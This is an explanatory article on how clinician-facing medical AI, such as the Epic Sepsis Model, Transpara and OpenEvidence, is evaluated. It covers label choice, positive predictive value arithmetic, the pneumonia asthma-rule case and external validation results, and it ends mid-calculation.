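# Reliable machine learning in high-stakes medical settings and the tools that justify a clinician's confidence

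## Models that advise clinicians and how their errors are counted

A clinician-facing model is a computer system that learns from past data and gives its output to a health professional, who decides what to do. The output may be a number, a mark on an X-ray or a written answer. Doctors and nurses rarely build these systems and seldom see the data behind them, so they need other reasons to rely on the output or set it aside. A confidence-building tool is anything that provides such a reason, such as a test on the hospital's own patients or a warning that a patient is unlike those in the training data. Research on reliable machine learning in medicine is largely about which of these tools work, and for whom.

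### Three kinds of model

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, sorts medical AI tools by function. Predictive tools estimate the risk of a future event, diagnostic tools interpret images and other tests, and generative tools write text. The guide also lists operational tools, which schedule staff and beds, and patient-facing tools, such as symptom checkers, but neither kind advises a clinician about a patient.

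A risk score is a predictive model that turns facts in a patient's health record into a number. A current example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a US seller of electronic health record software. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls the model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Its second version, released in 2022, uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures. It combines a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no splits on values such as heart rate or white cell count, and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the trees before it. Together they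 produce a score from 0 to 100, which the software recomputes every 15 minutes for every adult in the hospital. Staff get an alert when the score passes a cut-off. Epic counted 731 hospitals using this version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

The score is not a percentage, although it looks like one. At the hospitals Dutta and colleagues studied, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

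Most medical AI devices allowed on the US market analyze images. Of the more than 1,300 AI devices on the Food and Drug Administration's list, 1,039 are imaging tools, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). One is Transpara, which searches mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer. It is a convolutional neural network, which passes small learned filters over an image to detect simple features such as edges, then larger patterns made of those features. The software marks suspicious regions and gives each exam a score from 1 to 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, a cost-effectiveness study of the software, scores of 1 to 7 mean low risk, 8 and 9 intermediate risk, and 10 elevated risk, and the maker has set the bands so that roughly a tenth of exams receive each score. A score of 10 therefore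 places an exam among the most suspicious tenth but does not mean that cancer is certain. Health services are still working out how to use these tools. In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI-assisted breast screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

The newest models that advise clinicians are language models that answer typed questions. OpenEvidence is the example with the best usage data. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, describes how it uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a curated set of medical sources, then a language model writes an answer from the passages found and cites them. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, a summary of research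 published in October 2026, reports that the number of US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners using the platform each month grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of their questions concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and about 14% were about diagnosis. Many questions fell outside the user's specialty, where the user is less able to notice a wrong answer.

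### Training data, outcome labels and test data

All three kinds of model learn from examples. For a risk score, the developers collect the records of past patients and give each an outcome label, such as sepsis or no sepsis, which is what the model should have predicted. A training program runs the records through the model, compares each score with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap. After many rounds, patients labelled as having sepsis tend to get high scores and the others low ones. Mass General Brigham, the Massachusetts hospital group in the study by Dutta and colleagues, trained its copy of the sepsis model on about 250,000 hospital visits from the first five months of 2023. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports that Transpara's version 1.7 was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms,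 over 10,000 of them with biopsy-proven cancers. Most of a language model's training, by contrast, uses no medical labels. The model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and later rounds of training steer it towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

The label deserves more attention than it usually gets, since it determines what the model predicts. No instrument measures sepsis directly, so Wong and colleagues turned a common research definition, Sepsis-3, into rules that a computer could apply to records. Under their rules, a patient has a suspected infection if staff took a culture of a body fluid and, within a set window around the culture order, started antibiotics, of which the patient received at least two doses. The patient has sepsis if a standard organ-failure score also worsened by two points or more at around the same time. Because the infection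 rule depends on what clinicians did, a patient whose infection nobody suspected has no culture and is recorded as not having sepsis.

Other reasonable definitions of sepsis identify different patients. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis-3 labelled 2.9% of them as sepsis, the definition used for US hospital quality reporting labelled 1.2%, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition labelled 2.0%. The number of patients counted as ill can therefore more than double depending on the definition, and every error count based on that label changes too.

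A label can also measure the wrong thing. Abdelqader and colleagues describe a well-known case in which US health systems used an algorithm to decide who should get extra help with managing their care. Its label was future cost, used as a proxy for future need. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs than equally ill patients of other groups, largely because they had less access to care. As a result, the algorithm missed many Black patients with high need, even though it predicted cost as designed.

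A pathologist can confirm cancer by examining tissue, but only women with a suspicious finding have a biopsy. Lehnen and colleagues counted a case as positive if tissue confirmed cancer, and as negative if further tests found none or if nobody recommended further tests. A cancer that every reader missed would therefore count as negative. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, another study of Transpara, partly addresses this problem by also counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed within 24 months after a screening exam that had seemed clear.

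Developers have to test a model on patients outside its training set, since a flexible enough model can simply memorise the training data. They usually start by holding back some records, perhaps a fifth, and scoring the finished model on those. This detects memorisation but little else, because the held-out patients come from the same wards, laboratory machines and habits of care as the training patients. Suppose the doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis. A model trained there can do well by treating the mere presence of a lactate result as a warning sign, and it will do just as well on the held-out patients. At a hospital that tests lactate routinely, the presence of a result does not help predict sepsis. Testing on held-out records also misses any flaw in the labels, because the same rule labelled both sets. Abdelqader and colleagues write that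 such tests almost always overstate how a model will perform in real use, and they treat external validation, a test on patients from another place, time or setting, as the minimum for clinical credibility.

There are steps between testing a model on held-out records and showing its scores to clinicians. Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model on patients who arrived in 2024, a year after the training patients, and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. This is a fairer test than holding out a fifth of the 2023 records, though it still covers only the group's own hospitals.

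### Counting errors in 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical example, a model checks 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have an illness, and raises an alert for each patient it identifies as ill. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who get an alert. At 80% sensitivity, the model flags 40 of the 50, leaving 10 missed cases. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness who get no alert. At 90% specificity, the model raises no alert for 855 of the other 950 patients and raises 95 false alerts.

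The staff now have 135 alerts, of which 40 are right. This share, about 30%, is the positive predictive value, the proportion of flagged patients who have, or go on to have, the condition. A nurse who knows only that a patient has been flagged needs this figure. It can't be worked out from the 80% and 90% alone, because those percentages describe what happens to patients whose state is already known.

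Now keep the model as it is and make the illness rarer, so that only 5 of the 1,000 have it.

| | 50 of 1,000 ill | 5 of 1,000 ill |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 4 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts | 95 | about 100 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 855 | about 895 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 4% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because they come from healthy patients, and there are about as many of those as before. The number of true alerts falls to a tenth of what it was. Staff who used to find a real case in roughly one alert in three would now find one in 26.

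The general rule, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who are ill, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This is easier to remember as odds. The model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of the rest, so an alert multiplies the odds of illness by eight. If 50 in every 1,000 patients are ill, an alert raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 8 to 19. If only 5 are ill, it raises them from 1 to 199 to 8 to 199, so illness is still unlikely. In real uses, the rate of illness often falls between those in the two columns. Sepsis, by the broadest of the three definitions above, affected 29 in every 1,000 hospital visits, and Lehnen and colleagues found breast cancer in about 7.5 of every 1,000 women screened.

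Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when illness is rare. In the first column, the model classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly. A model that never raised an alert would classify 950 correctly but miss all 50 patients who are ill.

Most models produce a score rather than an alert, and somebody has to choose when that score leads to action. When the score is a probability, the decision threshold is the value at or above which staff act. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In the invented hospital, a lower threshold might raise sensitivity to 90% and reduce specificity to 80%, giving 45 true alerts, 5 missed cases and 190 false alerts. A higher threshold might give 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, with 30 true alerts, 20 missed cases and 19 false alerts. With the same model and patients, 19% of alerts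 are correct at the lower threshold and 61% at the higher one.

The scores alone cannot determine which threshold is better, because the choice must reflect how the hospital weighs false alerts against missed cases. A false sepsis alert takes up nursing time and perhaps leads to needless antibiotics, as Abdelqader and colleagues point out, while a missed case may result in death. Two further measures do not depend on a single threshold. The AUROC summarises how well a model ranks ill patients above the others, and calibration describes how closely its stated probabilities match observed outcomes.

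A published error count also depends on what is treated as one case. The sepsis model scores each patient 96 times a day, so Wong and colleagues counted both per hospital stay and per score. If a patient's score passes the threshold at hour 10 and stays above it until sepsis develops at hour 30, the per-stay count records one true alert, 20 hours early. If each score is instead judged by whether sepsis begins within four hours, the 16 scores in the last four hours are right and the 64 before them are false alarms. Both counts are valid, but the first is closer to measuring whether the model found the patient at all, and the second to measuring how far staff can trust the score at a given moment. A positive predictive value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

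These counts suit models that output a yes, a no or a number. A written answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and someone has to grade it before its errors can be counted.

### Who acts on the output and who answers for the decision

A sepsis alert goes to the ward or emergency staff, who may examine the patient, order cultures and start antibiotics, or may judge the alert false and carry on. Breast screening has more steps. In the German programme that Lehnen and colleagues studied, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the result from the Transpara software. If the software gave a score of 10, the exam went to a meeting of two readers and a programme director, who decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. This happened even if both radiologists had found nothing. A doctor using a language model may have no fixed procedure to follow, and may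 just ask a question, read the answer and do what seems right.

On paper, clinicians are responsible for the decisions they make with a model's advice. OpenEvidence's terms of use (2025) make the professional "solely responsible" for evaluating the information and for any use of it in treatment decisions. The same terms describe the service as educational and informational, and no substitute for clinical judgment, although about half of the questions clinicians ask it are about clinical decisions. Abdelqader and colleagues find that this pattern is general. Vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms, hospitals point to the vendor's certification, and the clinician's name is on the order. Clinicians are accountable for what happens next whether they follow the model or override it, and they usually can't see how it reached its output.

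## Why high-stakes decisions need evidence that a model can be relied on

People use spam filters and film recommendations without any evidence that they are reliable, and little goes wrong. Clinicians are accountable for decisions based on advice they can't inspect, which is uncomfortable, but that alone doesn't show that they need special evidence before relying on a model. The case for requiring more evidence for a medical model depends on several claims about the decisions it informs, and it is weaker wherever one of those claims is false.

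### The argument from stakes

Doctors in emergency departments must decide, for example, whether a patient with pneumonia can safely go home, and researchers have built models for this decision since the 1990s. A mistake can kill and often can't be undone. A patient who goes home with tablets and gets worse overnight may return too late for stronger treatment. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, cite estimates of 4.1 million US cases a year and 1.2 million admissions, so even a rare error would recur many times.

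Needless admissions also do harm. The same paper reports that hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, and a hospital ward is risky for someone with a weak immune system. Still, most doctors would accept many needless admissions to prevent one death at home. A model trained only to maximize accuracy doesn't reflect that preference.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) measured how the costs assigned to different errors affect a model that classifies patients as low or high risk. One program generated if-then rules from hospital records, such as a rule that patients under 23 with adequate blood oxygen are at low risk. A second program chose the set of rules with the lowest total cost of errors. The researchers varied the cost of classifying a patient who died as low risk,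 relative to the cost of classifying a survivor as high risk. They tested each set of rules on 4,352 patients, of whom 451 had died.

| Relative cost of a missed death | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 | 90% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 | 74% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 | 45% |

The most accurate version of the rules was also the most dangerous. It gave missed deaths and needless warnings equal weight and was 90% accurate, but it called almost everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients called low risk. The rules achieved this only when a missed death counted 30 times as much as a needless warning, and that version was wrong about more than half of all patients.

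A good average can also hide bad results in a group that any doctor would recognise. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have had an organ transplant. If it is right about 930 (97%) of the other 960 patients but only 20 of the 40 transplant patients, its overall accuracy is 95%, even though it is wrong about half of the transplant patients.

Doctors could tolerate these problems if they could check each answer before acting on it, but they can check only some. A radiologist can look again at a region that the software has marked, and a physician can open a source that a language model cites. A predicted risk of death gives them nothing comparable to check, and the outcome is known only days or weeks after the decision. Staff have even less time in intensive care, where they need to know immediately which vital signs triggered an alarm, as Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher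 (2025) note in *Before the Clinic*.

Doctors also have to account for their decisions afterwards. If a doctor sends a patient home because of a low risk score and the patient dies, the doctor owes the family an explanation, and citing the score is a poor one unless the doctor had good reason to believe such scores.

If these claims hold, clinicians need evidence that they can rely on a model before they act, and that evidence has to cover the kind of patient they are treating and the kind of error they most fear. A hospital can reasonably ask for less evidence when a model can do less damage. For example, software that only changes the order in which radiologists read the day's scans can do less damage because they will still read every scan.

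### The asthma rule

The project that produced those rules also produced one of the best-known cautionary cases in medical machine learning. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model using the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia. The patients had been in 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and about 11% of them died there. Each record held 46 findings from early in the stay, including age, blood pressure, X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. For all eight models, the death rate was below 1.5% among the roughly 30% of patients ranked most likely to survive.

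*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that when the project considered a clinical trial, the most accurate candidate was a neural network, which passes a patient's findings through layers of adjustable weights. On one of the project's datasets, the network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up one weight per finding. This means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, the network ranked the pair correctly 86% of the time and logistic regression 77%. On the 14,199 records, the gap in AUROC was only about 0.02.

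Then the rule-learning program produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network as a graduate student, took the rule to the project's doctors. In a 2017 conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, he recalled that they considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals treated them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This earlier and more intensive treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

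So the rule correctly described what had happened to patients in hospital. The trouble was that the project wanted a model to help decide who could stay out of hospital. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) treats the case as an error in choosing what to predict. The label recorded deaths under the care that patients actually received, while doctors needed to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care. For the admission decision, the difference comes down to two probabilities:

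- what the model learned: P(death | findings, under the care actually given)
- what the doctor needed: P(death | findings, if treated at home)

Patients who are less likely to die in hospital can still be in more danger if sent home. In a hypothetical example, 5% of asthma patients die when treated in hospital and 20% would die at home, while the figures for other patients are 10% and 12%. A model trained on hospital records would rank the asthma patients as safer, but sending 100 of them home would cause 15 extra deaths, compared with two for 100 of the other patients.

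Like other flaws in a label, this one would not have shown up in tests on held-out records. The asthma patients in the test set had received the same prompt care, so the model would have performed well even when tested on them alone. Cooper and colleagues knew of the general weakness in 1997. Because all their patients were inpatients, they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have given the best data, but they judged such a trial unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home.

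The team could have corrected the network's handling of asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but it was easy to fix by changing the asthma weight from negative to zero or positive. The team rejected the network because nobody could tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that they were low risk. The project used logistic regression instead, although it was somewhat less accurate.

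That caution looks more justified in hindsight. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model, simple enough to inspect, on the same 14,199 records. It reproduced the asthma pattern, so the evidence for that pattern does not depend on anyone's memory of the 1990s. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. The original team had noticed neither pattern. The old network had plausibly learned these patterns too, but this is an inference.

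The explanation for the asthma pattern is less certain than most retellings suggest. Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014), in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, found a similar pattern in Swiss national records. Among 2,700 pneumonia inpatients with asthma, 1.4% died in hospital, compared with 4.8% of patients of the same age and sex who had no chronic lung disease. The records did not show who went to intensive care. The researchers suggest that inhaled steroids might protect the lungs, that people with asthma might get treatment earlier, or that doctors might admit them with milder pneumonia.

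Other studies complicate matters further. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014), the 139 patients with asthma were on average nine years younger than the other pneumonia patients and less severely ill on arrival, but died at about the same rate. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found that among hospital patients with COVID-19 in Spain, the odds of dying were about a quarter lower for those with asthma. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, which studied people already in intensive care with severe sepsis, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain that gap, because everyone in the comparison had been admitted.

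The rule is still unsafe to act on. Many asthma patients might do well at home if their low death rate is due to steroids or milder illness, but sending them home could kill them if the low rate is due to hospital treatment. Inpatient records alone cannot show which explanation is correct, and a model trained on them would recommend home treatment either way.

The later pneumonia study, from 2005, used better data. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues included patients treated at home as well as in hospital, and they counted admission to intensive care for respiratory failure or shock as a bad outcome, along with death and severe complications. Patients saved by intensive care therefore no longer looked low-risk, although those admitted there purely as a precaution still might have looked low-risk.

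### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted confidence

The pneumonia network deserved the doctors' trust, judging by its test scores. But trust, trustworthiness and warranted confidence are different things, though everyday speech runs them together. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something when they stand to lose if it fails. A model is trustworthy in a particular use if it performs there as its developers say it does. Warranted confidence is trust based on evidence of trustworthiness, and that evidence must be something that would have looked different if the model were unreliable. A doctor who relies on a good model because its screen looks professional is right only by luck, since an unreliable model could have the same screen.

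Increasing clinicians' trust is a poor goal in itself. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, endorse the view that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. They interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that predicts suitable treatments from patient questionnaires. The psychologists would rely on it for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, if it had safeguards like flagging suicide risk. They also wanted to keep seeing evaluation data. Such interviews show what people say would earn their trust, which may differ from what would justify it.

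Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, distinguishes intrinsic trust, which clinicians gain when a model's reasoning makes sense to them, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence that the model works. Kelly argues that understandable reasoning gets clinicians to engage with a model, but that evidence of performance should decide whether a hospital deploys it. Kelly proposes that developers explicitly promise that the model's probabilities match outcomes, that its performance holds up across patient groups, and that it signals uncertainty when a case is unfamiliar. The hospital would check the evidence for each promise and investigate, recalibrate or suspend the model if performance declines. The framework assigns these duties but does not settle legal liability.

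The asthma case is a problem for this division of labour. The network might have met all of those guarantees on inpatient records, and someone noticed the fault only because they read a rule and found it odd. Test results can justify confidence only when the test measures what the decision depends on. Discovering that it doesn't may take a person who knows medicine and can see what the model has learned.

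### Double standards and delay

Doctors' reasoning is also opaque, and they are often wrong about how sure they should be. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) note in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that specialists in fields from radiology to pathology often disagree with each other to a degree that would be unacceptable in other sciences. Doctors can give reasons for a decision, but they may have constructed those reasons afterward. This raises the question of why software should have to meet a standard that nobody applies to the doctors who use it.

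Hospitals already demand evidence about doctors, including examinations, years of supervised practice and a licence that a regulator can withdraw. A new model has no such history, so it has to be tested instead. A fault in a widely used model can also affect more patients than one doctor's blind spot, because it recurs wherever the model runs, and a single sepsis model runs in hundreds of US hospitals. Doctors also know things that are not in the data. Everyone treating patients on the pneumonia project knew that asthma was dangerous, but the network had only the findings and the outcomes.

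These replies answer only part of the objection. A hospital that rejects a model for being opaque or imperfect, without checking how its own doctors do on the same patients, holds the model to a standard that current care might fail. The fair comparison is between care with the model and care without it. Even that comparison is hard when specialists disagree, because researchers often use specialists' judgments as the labels for testing the model.

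The worry about delay is more serious. If a model would save lives, longer testing means that some patients die who could have been saved, and those patients are hard to identify. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small gains in prediction for a disease as common and costly as pneumonia would probably improve care significantly. By that reasoning, the earlier decision to shelve the most accurate model may have harmed some patients. Nobody knows how many, if any, because no trial tested that model and the 2005 estimate of benefit rested on assumptions that Cooper and colleagues said needed further study.

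Researchers can test a model with patients before all doubt about it is gone. Cooper and colleagues suggested in 1997 that researchers could randomly give some clinicians access to a model and not others, then compare how patients fared and how many stayed at home. Such a trial avoids the ethical problem of randomising patients, because a doctor still makes every decision. Easier checks can come first, using stored records or live patients with the model's scores hidden from staff. A hospital can also require more evidence when the stakes are higher, starting with uses where mistakes are easy to reverse.

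Strict standards probably aren't what holds most models back, either. According to Cabitza and colleagues, researchers have developed thousands of medical models in the past decade but tested very few of them prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive. Most of these models have never faced a demanding test. The objection to strict standards is stronger once good trials show that patients do better with a model. Anyone who then asks for more evidence, such as a full account of how the model works, should be able to name the danger that evidence would rule out.

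### Aviation, self-driving cars, lending and the courts

Aviation is the usual example of how to manage deadly risks. Regulators expect the makers of airliners to show that a system failure that could cause a crash is extremely improbable, conventionally less than one in a billion flight hours. No medical model could meet a standard like that, since patients vary far more than aircraft of one type and nobody has a billion comparable cases. Medicine could more easily adopt aviation's practice of investigating failures. A plane crash is obvious, and independent experts look for the cause. When a pneumonia patient dies at home, the disease seems to explain the death, and perhaps nobody connects it with a model's low risk score. An airline can also safely ground a doubtful aircraft, but patients stay ill while a hospital waits for better evidence.

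A person supervising a self-driving car may have only a second or two to notice a mistake and take over, while a nurse with a sepsis alert usually has at least a few minutes. The car's software also acts directly, whereas a clinician-facing model only advises. The clinician can reject a bad recommendation, although people tend to accept automated advice too readily. Feedback is much faster on the road, where a collision may follow an error within seconds and engineers can replay the sensor data.

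Lending and criminal justice are closer matches for the pneumonia case. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, and a court that jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have appeared if released. In both fields, earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, just as earlier hospital admissions hid what happens to asthma patients treated at home.

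People can contest lending and court decisions more easily than medical ones. US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons, and a defendant can challenge a ruling with a lawyer's help. A patient sent home by a doctor may never learn that a model's score influenced the decision. But doctors and patients usually want the same outcome, which is often not true of banks and applicants. A patient who gets worse can also return for a second assessment if there is still time.

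Caruana uses the contrasting case of insurance to explain why the asthma rule was neither right nor wrong in itself. A model that gives asthma patients a low risk of death would suit an insurer setting prices and reserves, because the insurer needs to predict deaths under the care that patients normally get, and the hospital records show deaths under that care.

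## Testing how well a sepsis alert separates high-risk from low-risk patients

Hospitals usually start testing a risk score by checking whether patients who develop the condition score higher than those who don't. The usual measure of this property, called discrimination, is the AUROC. The result can depend heavily on the testing method. Research teams outside Epic have reported AUROCs for the Epic Sepsis Model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94.

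### What the AUROC measures

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 40 and 12, and four patients without it score 3, 5, 8 and 20. Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each patient who doesn't gives eight pairs. The patient with sepsis scores higher in every pair except 12 against 20, so the AUROC is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875.

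AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability described above. The AUROC therefore summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use.

Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, so it can't measure calibration, such as whether a score of 40 means a 40% risk. The AUROC also depends on which patients are compared, since it is easy to rank someone in septic shock above someone with a sprained ankle. In Dutta and colleagues' test at Mass General Brigham, 68% of hospital visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is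 probably more relevant to a ward doctor, whose patients were all ill enough to be admitted.

### Version 1 in outside hospitals

External validation, which tests a finished model on patients from another place, time or setting, is less common than it should be. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes for intensive care patients with sepsis. Only 27 reported external validation, and three tested a model prospectively.

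Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It used a form of logistic regression, with inputs that included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

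In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, in which its AUROC was 0.63. As Abdelqader and colleagues recount, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model might have helped patients with sepsis who were flagged and had gone without timely antibiotics, but the Michigan team found that these were just 7% of the patients with sepsis.

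Michigan's result was fairly typical. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest figures came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, while one hospital with a sepsis rate of 4% had an AUROC of 0.72. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. This is plausible because very sick patients without sepsis can look much like patients who are developing it.

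*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports another weakness. Using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, the researchers took each patient's highest score, then repeated the analysis with fewer of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
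| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians began tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, which are useless as a warning. The middle row still overstates the model's performance. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs that organs are short of oxygen) before the patient met the criteria. A model that uses antibiotics as an input can raise a patient's score because a doctor has already ordered them. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

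The AUROC of 0.87 has apparently misled readers as well. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. But an AUROC of 0.87 means that, in 87% of pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score. The model flagged 79% of sepsis patients in that analysis.

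Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder because the record holds less information. Kamran and colleagues also tested a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The method may also have put version 1 at a disadvantage. The analysis excluded a patient's scores after a clinician acted, but used the highest score from the whole stay for patients who never had such an order. That imbalance might explain why version 1's AUROC fell below 0.5.

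### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic lets hospitals retrain version 2 on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it during live use in four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital stays, including emergency department visits. All four systems had retrained the model, so the study measures how well it performs on later patients at hospitals whose data it was trained on, not how well the standard version works.

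To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis patients in each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
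| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients.

A hospital installing the model can't safely copy another's threshold, because the score needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients. How often the alerts are right also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

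Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at spotting infections patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital. Most sepsis cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, while most at the Michigan and Oregon hospitals, which treat more complex patients, began later.

The AUROCs also leave out many of the fastest cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless the results of a complete blood count, a routine blood test, are available. The study therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without those results. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so it gave advance warning for only about 42% of the hospital's sepsis patients.

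Live testing can also inflate an alert's measured accuracy, because the alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after version 2 arrived, and all four systems had already been using alerts from version 1. Mass General Brigham hid the scores from clinicians and still found an AUROC of 0.89, so the effect was probably small.

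### Why most alerts are false

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, in the Boston area. Tufts ran the standard version without tuning it to local patients or showing clinicians the scores. The researchers counted a score of 25 or more as an alert, using the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

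Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 stays, or 3.3%. The model had an AUROC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, which sounds respectable. But its positive predictive value was only 14.5%, and the arithmetic shows why:

- Among the 1,049 stays with sepsis, the model flagged 62%, or 650.
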